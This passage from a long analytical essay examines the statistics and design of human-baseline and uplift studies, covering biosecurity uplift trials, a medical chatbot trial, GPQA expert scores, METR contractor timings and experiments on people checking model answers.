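If the two gains are equally uncertain, the difference between them has a standard error about 1.4 times that of either gain and twice that of the average gain across both profiles. This is the basis for the rule of thumb that estimating the difference as precisely as the average requires four times as many people.

OpenAI's reported significance results are enough to estimate a likely range for the experts' standard error. The researchers used one-sided t-tests, which divide a gain by its standard error and check whether the result passes a cut-off. With two groups of 25, the usual cut-off is about 1.68. They then applied a Bonferroni correction, which raises the cut-off when there are many tests, to limit false alarms. Five measures, five tasks and two profiles make 50 tests. If the correction covered all 50, the cut-off would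 rise to about 3.27.

After the correction, none of the differences was significant. The researchers said in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been their only test. If the footnote refers to the experts' gain of 0.88, that gain was between 1.68 and 3.27 times its standard error, so the standard error was between about 0.27 and 0.52. If it refers to both profiles combined, the upper limit is about 0.48, which changes little. The table below shows 95% intervals for accuracy using standard errors of 0.27 and 0.52, assuming that the students' gain was as uncertain as the experts'.

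| | Estimate | If each gain's standard error is 0.27 | If each gain's standard error is 0.52 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' gain | 0.88 | 0.34 to 1.42 | −0.17 to 1.93 |
| Students' gain | 0.25 | −0.29 to 0.79 | −0.80 to 1.30 |
| Difference between the gains | 0.63 | −0.13 to 1.39 | −0.83 to 2.09 |

Even in the more favourable case, the interval for the difference includes zero. The data are compatible with experts gaining over a point more than students, or with both gaining the same amount. For the difference to be clearly above zero, the students' standard error would have to be below about 0.17, meaning their scores varied much less than the experts'. The evidence that experts gained more in completeness is probably weaker still, since that difference is only 0.41.

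In the first column of intervals, the experts' gain is clearly above zero and the students' isn't. Concluding that GPT-4 helps experts but not students would be a common mistake, because the students' interval extends to 0.79, well inside the experts' interval. One significant result and one non-significant result can easily differ by chance.

A larger study with the same design could narrow these intervals without removing the confound. With 2,500 people in each group instead of 25, a difference of 0.63 would be far too large to attribute to chance, but it could still be due to the experts' unrestricted model.

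### The dispute over the statistics

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, replied that the researchers had analysed their data wrongly and that the results should worry people. He objected mainly to their use of the Bonferroni correction, which protects against researchers making many comparisons and reporting whichever one is statistically significant. He argued that the study had one obvious question from the start, whether a model makes people more accurate, and that a single test of it needs no correction.

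He has a good point, and the researchers concede the arithmetic behind it in the footnote. His point also fits the study's purpose. The researchers wanted a tripwire, an early signal that a model might be dangerous, and they wrote that missing a real effect may be much worse here than a false alarm. A Bonferroni correction makes false alarms rarer but makes missing a real effect more likely.

On the other hand, the report treats accuracy as one of five outcome measures and doesn't name total accuracy as the main one. Choosing it after seeing the results would bring back the freedom to pick a favourable test, which the correction is meant to control. A compromise is to correct for ten tests, one for each measure in each profile. The cut-off would then be about 2.68, and the experts' gain would pass if its standard error was below 0.33, which is possible but far from certain. Naming a single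 main test before recruiting anyone, as Marcus recommended for a follow-up, would have avoided the argument.

OpenAI set 8 out of 10 as the threshold for a worrying score and counted how many people reached it on each task. More people did so with GPT-4 on almost every task, but again the differences weren't significant. Marcus called the threshold arbitrary and correctly noted that splitting scores at 8 loses information. For example, a rise from 3 to 7 counts as no change. OpenAI also tried other thresholds and got similar results at 7, while hardly anyone reached 9 on most tasks.

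Marcus then used the same counts to argue that GPT-4 helps experts. On each of the five tasks, more experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 than without it, and he compared this to five coin flips all coming up tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did all five tasks, so the results aren't independent. If the GPT-4 group happened to contain slightly better biologists, it would tend to do better on every task, so the chance of it leading on all five is higher than 1 in 32 even if GPT-4 doesn't help.

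He also highlighted one task on which four of 25 experts reached the threshold with GPT-4 and one of 25 without it, a fourfold increase. If the same five people would have succeeded with or without GPT-4, random assignment would still put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. This was also the most striking result among several tasks, and corrections for multiple comparisons are meant to account for that kind of selection.

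His broader warning is more convincing. A non-significant result from groups of 25 doesn't show that a model has no effect, and OpenAI acknowledged that its study could detect only very large effects. Studies with newer models have since reported much stronger results. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), for example, people with limited training performed at or above expert level on some tasks.

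Walsh thought neither this study nor a similar one by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, should be taken as conclusive. RAND had 15 teams plan an attack on paper, some with a chatbot and some without, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Partway through, it added a team that was very experienced with language models. That team scored almost twice as high as comparable teams, and RAND concluded that who was on a team appeared to matter more than whether it had a chatbot.

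One team is limited evidence, but the estimates from the OpenAI study support the same conclusion. A standard error between 0.27 and 0.52 implies that the average accuracy of people in the same profile and condition had a standard deviation of about 1 to 1.8 points. Part of that spread is chance on five tasks, and the rest is differences between people. With both included, experts with the same tools differed from one another by at least as much as GPT-4 raised their average.

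## Novices with models compared with experts without them

OpenAI gave GPT-4 to half of its experts and half of its students. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, instead compared scores between novices in biology who were given newer models and experts who had no model. "In silico" means that people did the tasks on a computer rather than in a laboratory. The comparison matters for biosecurity because dangerous work with pathogens takes years of training, which keeps most people from attempting it.

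### Who took part and how long they had

The researchers counted people as novices if they reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten people, the "non-STEM cohort", answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film or psychology, but one was a computer science student, and a participant mentioned "past wet lab work" in notes on one question. Another 47 people, who had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python, did the coding and long problem-solving tasks, usually one each. Since the two cohorts did different tasks, their scores don't show whether STEM novices gain more from a model than non-STEM novices.

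Participants without a model could search the web but had to avoid its AI summaries. Participants with models could use several, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and compare the replies. The ten non-STEM participants switched between the two conditions from task to task, so an unusually able person raised the averages for both conditions without distorting the gap between them. However, participants could use biology they had learned from a model in later tasks without one, which would make the models look slightly less helpful than they were.

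The novices had at least three times as long as the experts. They had up to 90 minutes per question on most of the multiple-choice tests and up to 13 hours for the longest task, while the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question. The experts had not seen the questions before and could use anything except models and colleagues.

The researchers could correct for some of this because they asked novices to record their best guess every half hour. Comparing a novice's answer after 30 minutes with an expert's final answer would be fairer, and it might change the result, since novices with models kept improving over time on one of the tests where they beat the experts.

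### The scores

Overall, the researchers report that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them, with a 95% interval of 2.63 to 6.87. This wording is misleading because 4.16 is an odds ratio. Novices without models got about 5% of answers right, or 1 right for every 19 wrong. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives 4.16 right for every 19 wrong, or about 18%, close to the paper's "over 17%". Novices with models were therefore about three and a half times as accurate. The ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%.

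These average scores come from the paper's text and use a scale from 0 to 1. A dash means the text has no score.

| Task set | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts, internet only | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 0.051 | 0.277 | 0.222 | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 0.104 | 0.413 | 0.310 | 0.411 (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 0.253 | 0.325 | 0.492 (best) |
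| LAB-Bench (practical research skills) | – | 0.422 | – | 0.605 (best) |
| Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions) | – | 0.278 | – | 0.107 (average), 0.211 (best) |
| Long-Form Virology | 0.582 | 0.534 | – | – |
| One coding task from ABC-Bench | 0.167 | 0.778 | – | – |

The first three tests are harder than ordinary multiple choice because each question lists several statements, and a participant has to pick out all the true ones and none of the false ones. Someone tossing a coin for each statement would get a five-statement question right about 3% of the time and a four-statement question about 6% of the time. On the virology test, novices who could only search the web may not have done much better than chance.

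Long-Form Virology was the only one of the eight task sets on which models didn't raise the novices' average. A model would probably have saved participants the most work by finding the key scientific paper, but the researchers had already given it to everyone.

Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four task sets for which expert scores existed. Their leads on the virology and pathogen tests were 0.055 and 0.103, and they trailed by 0.072 in molecular biology. All of these novice scores come from the same ten people, so they are less certain than the number of questions suggests. The virology test had 60 questions, with two participants per question. If that means 120 answers from novices with models, and each answer is independent, the standard error of their average is

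√(0.277 × 0.723 / 120) ≈ 0.041.

The lead of 0.055 is only 1.3 times as large, even before allowing for uncertainty in the experts' score. The same calculation gives 1.9 for the pathogen test, which had 40 questions. The evidence that models helped these ten novices a great deal is much stronger than the evidence that the novices overtook the experts on any particular test.

Models alone often scored higher than novices using models. On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 0.492, while novices with models scored 0.253. The novices had several models to choose from and couldn't know which would score highest, so the best model is a demanding standard. On the pathogen test, novices with models matched the average model almost exactly.

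Humanity's Last Exam was the main exception, as the novices beat even the best model there. The researchers suggest that exchanges between a person and a model are especially useful for open-ended questions. Another possible explanation is that a few participants found the questions, which are available online in full. The team stopped collecting data on that test early because of this.

### The experts who never got a model

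The virology scores show what is missing from the design:

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 0.051 | 0.277 |
| Experts | 0.222 | **not tested** |

The three scores are enough to show whether an untrained person with a model can reach the level of a trained person without one. They don't show whether training still helps once everyone has a model, because that requires a score for trained people with a model.

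If the models raised the experts' score by 0.226, as they did the novices', the experts would reach about 0.45 and keep their whole lead. If the models instead multiplied the experts' odds of a right answer by about 7, as they did the novices', the experts would reach 0.67 and the lead would grow. But if everyone copied the models, the experts would score about 0.28, the same as the novices. Experts could score below the novices if they trusted their own judgement over a model that was usually right.

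OpenAI's 2024 study gave experts a model, but it used only GPT-4 and different tasks, so it can't supply the missing comparison. The simplest remedy would be to give the same experts new questions of the same kind, the same models and the same 90 minutes. Without that, the claim that "novices with AI outperform experts" applies only to experts working without models, which is becoming less common.

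### A trial in a real laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether a model helps novices do physical laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques and randomly gave 77 of them access to models, while the other 76 had only the internet. Participants came to a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training and four hours of instruction in using language models, but nobody showed them how to do the experiments. They also had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

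These novices had more background in biology than the ten who answered written questions, most of whom had never studied the subject. Half were from biological fields and about a third from other STEM fields. They count as novices because they lacked hands-on experience.

The main outcome was whether participants completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus of the kind laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with models completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is not significant.

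So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Active Site, which ran the trial, reports in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that many experts had also predicted a larger effect.

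The trial is still evidence against very large effects. If models had multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.16, as they did for correct answers on the computer tasks, the success rate would have risen from 6.6% to about 23%, which is 3.4 times the rate without models. The upper limit of the trial's 95% interval is 2.62 times. At a 23% success rate, about 17 of the 77 people with models would have finished, instead of four.

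The results for partial progress look better for the models, which probably helped a little. People who had them did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture (68.8% against 55.3%), and more of them reached 21 of the 22 procedural steps tracked. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an analysis they planned only after seeing the data. It estimated that the success rate on a typical task was 1.4 times as high with models as without, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

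The team also found no clear sign that prior biology experience changed how much the models helped with cell culture (P = 0.27). This is weak evidence that background doesn't matter, because everyone in the trial was a novice or close to one.

### Why written and physical tasks give different answers

Both studies used o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so differences in models can't account for much of the contrast. Newer models now outperform all three, so neither study shows what novices could do today.

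A more obvious reason is that people can copy a written answer. The history student who pastes in a pH of 6.98 gets full marks. To grow healthy cells, she has to keep them free of contamination and notice when they look wrong, which is hard to learn from a paragraph of text. Participants in both groups of the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

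This explanation doesn't fit all the results, however. Models helped most clearly with cell culture, which is very hands-on. Participants had more trouble getting useful help with DNA assembly, which is closer to a written problem because much of the difficulty lies in choosing the right fragments and reagents. The models often suggested the wrong ones. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without them, but the two groups' requests were correct about equally often.

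Partial help is also hard to detect from how many people complete a long procedure. Suppose 12% of the people who succeed at cell culture finish the other two core tasks, with or without a model. Raising success at cell culture from 55.3% to 68.8% would then raise completion of all three tasks from 6.6% to 8.3%, or about one extra person out of 77. A written test scores each question separately, so help on one question still raises the total score when the person fails another.

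Finally, the expert who writes a test question has already decided which details matter and described them in the right terms, whereas a novice in the laboratory with a flask of cloudy liquid has to work out what to tell the model. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong reply or know what to ask next, while trained researchers can do both. If so, experts with models might have gained more in the laboratory, but the trial included no experts.

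### Where people lose a model's answer

A medical trial shows this problem more directly. Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford recruited 1,298 members of the British public and gave them scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man with a sudden severe headache. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do next, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they normally would.

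Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Just add humans* give these results:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right next step |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| People with their usual methods | 47.0% | no significant difference from people with models |

People with models did worse than the control group at naming a condition (34.5% versus 47.0%). VentureBeat reports that the control group was "76% more likely" to succeed, but its success rate was only about 36% higher, so the 76% is presumably another odds ratio.

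The transcripts show that information was lost both when participants described their symptoms and when the model responded. One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, mentioned severe stomach pain after a takeaway but left out its location and frequency. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Two others described symptoms of the same brain bleed to GPT-4o. According to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, the model told the one who wrote "worst headache ever" to get immediate help and the one with a "terrible headache" to rest in a dark room.

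GPT-4o named at least one relevant condition in 65.7% of its conversations, about twice as often as participants did in their final answers. Blackburn (2025), in *Bot-ched advice*, reports that the right diagnosis often came up during a conversation but the person had dropped it by the end. The models also made wrong suggestions, and most participants had no medical knowledge to help them choose. Taking the figures at face value, about 29 percentage points were lost before the model named the condition and at least another 31 afterwards. This split is rough because the 94.9% is an average over three models, while the 65.7% is for GPT-4o alone.

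Participants were acting out a script, as The Decoder's *AI's medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* points out, whereas real patients know exactly where it hurts. But the script contained the details that participants left out, and real patients have no script to consult. The team also had language models play the patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the human participants, so they would be a poor substitute for a human panel.

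In ChatBench, people more often failed to get the right answer from the model than failed to use it once they had it. Chang and colleagues looked at questions that GPT-4o alone answered correctly in all 50 attempts but that a person using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of these conversations. In the rest, it gave a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or omitted a number. People still gained from the chatbots overall. When they first tried a question alone, they later corrected 54% of their wrong answers with a chatbot's help and changed only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones.

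The novices in the biology study could paste in the whole question, so they had a different problem. Most of them checked the models' replies against other sources at some point, and about half expressed doubt about which of several models to believe. The researchers found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and they suspect that many participants trusted the models too little. Too little trust could also partly explain why the GIM participants scored below Gemini, since they may have expected it to be wrong more often than it was.

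Trusting the model more is good advice only for people who know less than it does, and they are often unable to tell whether they do. When novices with models said they were 100% confident, they scored only about 0.45 on average. A virologist might recognise which of two conflicting replies was right, but might also overrule a correct one out of habit.

Medical training, at least, doesn't reliably enable people to make full use of a model. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024) summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians in which having a model didn't significantly improve diagnostic reasoning over conventional resources, although the model did well alone. The physicians and Bean's participants worked on different cases, so we can't tell which group made less use of the model's knowledge.

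## GPQA: PhDs inside and outside their own field

The physicians in that trial were working on medical cases, but a STEM PhD on a general panel may get a question from any science, most of which they never trained in. The best-known measurement of how much this matters comes from GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry by David Rein and colleagues. A question is Google-proof if a capable person without training in the field can't answer it even with a search engine. To test for that, the team recruited people with doctoral training in other fields.

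### How the team tested its questions

In a post on an NYU website, Rein explains that specialists wrote the questions and two other experts in the same field tried to answer each one. Three "non-experts" then tried it too. From the New World's *GPQA is not a reasoning benchmark* describes these non-experts as PhD candidates in other domains, and Rein counts their hours as expert time in a rough budget.

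The experts chose the writer's answer 65% of the time. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the non-experts did so 34% of the time, although they could search the web without restriction. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. If people guess whenever they don't know, a score of 65% means they knew about 53% of the answers, and 34% means they knew about 12%.

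Lack of time or effort probably doesn't explain the gap. Rein budgeted roughly 15 minutes for each expert attempt and 20 for each non-expert attempt, but the non-experts spent more than 35 minutes per question on average. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, with large bonuses for correct answers.

The 65% understates how often the experts agreed with the answer key once they had seen it. Rein's team read all the experts' responses and found that in 25% of the cases where an expert had chosen a different answer, the expert explained how they had gone wrong. Counting those cases as agreement gives

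0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35 ≈ 0.74.

The 74% score discounts mistakes by the experts and keeps every question, but *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as the score after removing flawed questions. The unadjusted 65% is the better human baseline, because someone who slips on a hard question has still answered it wrong. The 74% is more useful for judging the answer key.

From the New World's commentary argues that GPQA mostly tests whether someone can retrieve specialist information. The non-experts' 34% score supports this up to a point, since they were practiced researchers with plenty of general reasoning ability. But knowing a field also includes knowing which method applies and which result looks wrong, and people don't pick that up from half an hour with a search engine. The gap between experts and non-experts reflects both kinds of knowledge, so it can't show how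 much comes from remembered facts.

### Selecting the questions that outsiders miss

Most AI developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. A question qualified if most of the non-experts got it wrong and either both experts answered it correctly or one did and the other made a clear mistake.

This rule widens the gap between the two groups, partly by picking questions that really do depend on specialist knowledge and partly by picking lucky and unlucky answers. Suppose that every question were equally hard for non-experts, each of whom had a 34% chance of getting it right. The chance that none of the three would succeed is 0.66³ ≈ 0.29, and the chance that exactly one would is 3 × 0.34 × 0.66² ≈ 0.44. About 73% of the questions would therefore pass the non-expert part of the rule. On those questions, the non-experts' recorded score would be

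(0.44 × 1/3) / 0.73 ≈ 0.20.

That is worse than guessing, but three new non-experts would score 34% on the same questions. GIM's top 15 participants had the same problem in reverse.

LabIndex, a catalogue of AI benchmarks, gives the original experts' accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* described a new panel of experts with PhDs, recruited to answer the Diamond questions. They scored just under 70%, according to a news report reposted in Human Progress' *In Awe Scientists Impressed by Latest ChatGPT Model o1*. One would expect a drop, because the original experts had helped to select the questions by answering them correctly. OpenAI's panel may also have been less closely matched to the questions, so selection may not account for all 11 points.

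GPQA therefore has at least four "expert" scores:

| Score | Who answered | Which questions |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | Original experts | All those the team collected |
| 74% | Original experts, with admitted mistakes forgiven | All those the team collected |
| 81.3% | Original experts | Diamond |
| Just under 70% | OpenAI's panel | Diamond |

People often mix up GPQA's expert scores. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* lists the 65% expert score next to Diamond, although Rein says it belongs to the unfiltered set. UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page attributes an expert baseline of 69.7% to the original paper, but that figure looks more like the score of OpenAI's panel.

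Choosing questions because someone got them wrong also risks including questions with a wrong answer key. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) assembled 319 medical exam questions, 80% of which a version of GPT-4 had got wrong according to the key. Two clinicians then answered each question with internet access, taking a median of 29 minutes. Neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of the questions. The researchers couldn't tell whether those questions were very hard, had faulty keys or reflected differences between British and American practice, so they set them aside. To keep such questions out of Diamond, GPQA requires experts to agree with the key.

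### What happens to a broad "STEM PhD" profile

GIM defined a STEM PhD as someone with deep knowledge of one STEM discipline. If a team hands questions to such people at random, the panel's expected score is

score = *s* × in-field accuracy + (1 − *s*) × out-of-field accuracy,

where *s* is the share of answers for which the question falls in the person's own field.

Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions from ten scientific fields, and everyone on the panel has a PhD in one of the ten. On average, a tenth of each person's questions are in their own field, whatever the mix of fields on the panel. If they answer 65% correctly in their own field and 34% outside it, as in GPQA, the expected score is 0.1 × 0.65 + 0.9 × 0.34 ≈ 0.37.

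| Share of questions in the person's own field | Expected score |
|---|---|
| All (the team matches people to questions) | 65% |
| One third (three equal fields) | 44% |
| One tenth (ten equal fields) | 37% |
| None | 34% |

Two teams could recruit the same people, use the same questions and accurately report "STEM PhD" baselines of 65% and 37%. A model that scored 50% would be well below PhD level in one paper and well above it in the other.

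Random assignment also hides differences between profiles. Suppose that STEM undergraduates get 45% in their own field and, like the PhDs, 34% outside it. The PhDs would then lead by 20 percentage points in their own field. With ten fields and random assignment, that lead would shrink to 2 points, and GIM's design could probably detect only gaps of about 7 points or more. A team that found no significant difference might conclude that doctoral training doesn't matter, even though it had mostly tested the PhDs outside their own fields. The gap should shrink less in GIM itself, because its writers tried to avoid specialist facts.

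The ten-field example is generous in assuming that everyone in a field knows it equally well. Rein points out that even experts in the same subdomain can have non-overlapping knowledge. Recchia and colleagues encountered this problem when they hired 20 people to check worked solutions to the Diamond questions. Seventeen had completed a PhD in a relevant field, but some still said they lacked the expertise for a particular question, which the researchers then reassigned.

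Letting people hand back questions works well for checking an answer key, but it would inflate a human baseline because participants would keep the questions they could answer. A team measuring a baseline should match people to questions beforehand, based on their training, and count any question they give up on as wrong.

### When the right field isn't enough

GPQA's questions are self-contained, so a chemist from any university can attempt the chemistry ones. Much professional work also depends on knowing a particular laboratory, company or codebase. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, compared people with and without that familiarity. They used real problems from one of METR's own code repositories. The repository's maintainers fixed the problems as part of their normal work,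 while outside contractors tried to fix the same ones.

METR's contractors have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most went to one of the world's top 100 universities, but they took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. For example, writing simple comments in ten files took a maintainer about 5 minutes and a contractor 93. Some contractors had to find out what a tool in the repository was, or remind themselves how a statistical method worked.

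Only four of the problems have times for both groups, and one of the contractors worked on a slightly different version. The maintainers' times also exclude the months they had already spent learning the code. Still, the result shows that one person can take ten times as long as another in the same profession on the same task, a larger difference than most panels would expect between their profiles.

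The contractors' disadvantage may be closer to a fixed delay at the start of each job than a constant multiple of the maintainers' time. Contractors needed 69 to 93 minutes for the three problems that took maintainers 5 minutes, and 113 minutes for one that took 20, so 15 more minutes of a maintainer's work added only about half an hour to a contractor's. If this held for longer jobs, a contractor might need a little over twice as long as a maintainer for a four-hour problem. Four problems are far too few to establish the pattern, and the contractor who spent 113 minutes submitted work that needed changes before it could be used. Still, the pattern suggests that time to learn the setting, like the reading time in *TasteVal*, could remove much of the gap on short tasks.

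The choice of people also changes how capable a model appears. METR rates models by the length of task they can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes contracted professionals, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Across the four problems, the contractors took about ten times as long in total as the maintainers (356 minutes against 35). At that ratio, a model rated at two hours using the contractors' times would be rated at 12 minutes using the maintainers' times. Kwa and colleagues found that the contractors' times better predicted which problems the models they tested could solve.

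Familiarity also helped when the two groups rated the submitted fixes. The maintainers' ratings correlated at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% for the contractors, and took an average of 3.5 minutes each instead of 8. The maintainers' agreement counts for more than agreement usually does because they decide whether a fix goes into the code.

### Models at 96%

When GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond. In September 2024, OpenAI's o1 scored 78% and beat the company's panel of PhDs. Two years later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reported a score of 96% for that model. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* page.

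Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* page had a different model in first place, with 95.45%, and now lists the test as archived because scores have saturated. These leading scores are too close to rank the models, because on 198 questions a score of 96% has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, and one question is worth half a point.

A model that scores 96% on Diamond gets about eight of the 198 questions wrong, and some of those errors may be due to faults in the test. Recchia and colleagues marked seven Diamond questions as unreliable because their experts disagreed with the question writers. A model that missed those seven and answered the other 191 correctly would score 96.5%. LabIndex reports a higher estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, which is that about 8% of the questions may be invalid. If so, a model that scores 96% must be matching the answer key on some invalid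 questions.

That is possible because a faulty question can still have a predictable answer. Rein discusses a physics question with incorrect wording and an error in a formula. One of the original experts still agreed with the question's writer and admitted to a careless mistake, and a physicist told Rein that the intended answer was recognisably correct. In his NYU post, Rein suggests estimating a test's ceiling from the rate at which experts agree with the answer key. Above that ceiling, higher scores increasingly reflect skill at predicting the question writers' mistakes.

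For the unfiltered questions, this ceiling would be 74%. For Diamond, Rein expected the share of sound questions to be between 74% and 100%, and current model scores suggest it is near the top of that range, unless models have memorised the answer key. The experts' scores of 70% or 81.3% show how one trained person does in a limited time. They are not a ceiling, because two people can do better. Diamond includes only questions that at least one of the two original experts answered correctly, so a "best human attempt" baseline of the kind used in *TasteVal* would be 100%.

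The non-experts' 34% is even more out of date. It comes from people who searched the web in 2023, while an out-of-field PhD who pastes the questions into a leading model today and copies its answers could expect to score about 96%. In-field PhDs using the same model could do better only on the few questions it gets wrong.

Finding those few is hard. Suppose an expert who would get 70% alone checks a model that gets 96%, and the expert's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. Over 100 questions, an expert who overrules the model whenever they disagree will correct about 3 wrong answers and spoil about 29 right ones. An out-of-field PhD who would get 34% alone would correct about 1 and spoil about 63.

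One proposal in Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) is to set problems that no expert can solve yet. One of Epoch AI's own tests consists of open mathematical problems whose solutions a computer program can check. Experts still have to choose the problems, but nobody has to judge the answers, and there is no expert score to compare with the model's.

Where no such program exists, experts can read the reasoning as well as solve the question again and compare answers. Recchia and colleagues gave their experts a worked solution to each Diamond question. Of the 191 solutions they kept, the experts revised or rewrote 45, found no problems in 143 and withheld judgement on 3. But these solutions were based on the question writers' own explanations, so most were already right, and approving them doesn't show that the experts would have caught a wrong one. The same experts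 also refined a deliberately flawed solution to each question, with the aim of making the error subtle enough to fool someone with limited scientific training, even one with time to look up the formulas and check the calculations.

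## Raters checking a model's answers with assistance

Most people who checked the Diamond solutions had PhDs in relevant fields. Other raters have to judge answers in fields they never studied, written by a model that may answer the questions better than they could. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people in that position.

Every question in both experiments had two options, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three-quarters of them. They told participants only that it was right most of the time. Because rejecting the model's answer meant choosing the other option, answering a question was the same task as judging the model's answer. A participant who accepted every answer without reading it would score 75%.

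### Questioning the model

For the first experiment, the team recruited 192 people in the UK through Prolific. It had planned to exclude anyone with professional experience in medicine or law, but so many people dropped out of a preliminary test that it opened the study to anyone with a good record on the platform. Each person answered one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a probability for each option, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then gave new probabilities. They weren't allowed to use other sources. The typical participant spent about seven minutes per question, and everyone earned £18.16.

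Half of the participants also read two arguments by the model, one for each option, before asking questions. In a separate random split, half knew they could earn an extra £6 if a model that imitated their way of questioning became at least 10 percentage points more accurate.

Participants answered 55% of the questions correctly on their own and 71% after talking to the model. The assisted score was still significantly below the 75% they would have scored by accepting all of the model's answers.

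The published figures are enough to work out where participants lost accuracy. The 192 participants gave 768 answers, and each faced one question on which the model was wrong. They corrected the model in 72 of those 192 cases. An overall accuracy of 71% means about 545 right answers, so about 473 of them came from the 576 cases in which the model was right. Participants therefore rejected about 103 right answers, more than the 72 wrong ones they corrected.

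The same accounting works for any rater who checks a model on two-option questions:

gain from checking = (1 − *a*) × *c* − *a* × *f*,

where *a* is the model's accuracy, *c* is the share of its wrong answers that the rater corrects, and *f* is the share of its right answers that the rater wrongly rejects. Here, the gain is 0.25 × 0.375 − 0.75 × 0.18 ≈ −0.04, or a loss of 4 percentage points.

Checking a model's answers is better than simply accepting them only if *c* is more than *a*/(1 − *a*) times as large as *f*. For a model that is right 75% of the time, *c* has to be more than three times *f*, but the participants' *c* was only about twice *f*. For a model that is right 96% of the time, *c* would have to be more than 24 times *f*.

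People who had read both arguments scored 73%, against 69% for the others, but the planned tests showed no overall benefit. An unplanned analysis showed that they did better than the others specifically when the model was wrong. Knowing about the bonus made no detectable difference.

### Searching the web after seeing the answer

Seven minutes with no outside source may be too little for anyone to catch a mistake, so the second experiment gave people far more time. The team hired 106 UK freelancers through Upwork who had already completed a smaller version of the task reliably. Over several weeks, they worked through 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban translation. For each, they saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then searched the web for about 20 minutes, without using chatbots, while recording their screens. Half of them also received six questions that GPT-4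 had written to guide their research.

Participants earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for all 48. The last 39 participants also got $15 for every correct answer. Ten others did the same research without seeing the model's answers.

| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the model's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw the model's answer and its research questions | 73% | 6 points |
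| Saw neither (10 people) | 73% | 12 points |
| Accepting every answer | 75% | 0 |

After up to 16 hours of research each, people who saw GPT-4's answers did no better than if they had accepted them all. The research questions GPT-4 wrote didn't help either. Experts reviewed the 72 questions about its 12 wrong answers and found that only 28 were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. The share was highest for surgery (10 of 18) and lowest for Lojban (4 of 18).

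The spread of scores, shown in the last column of the table, matters for anyone who mixes profiles. Scores had a standard deviation of 4 points among people who saw only the model's answer and 12 points among the ten people without the model. If each person had a 74% chance of getting each of the 48 questions right, independently of everyone else, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of √(0.74 × 0.26 / 48) ≈ 6 points. Differences in difficulty between questions can narrow the spread, but the ten people without the model answered the same questions. Two of those ten scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than all 106 people who had seen the model's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58.3%.

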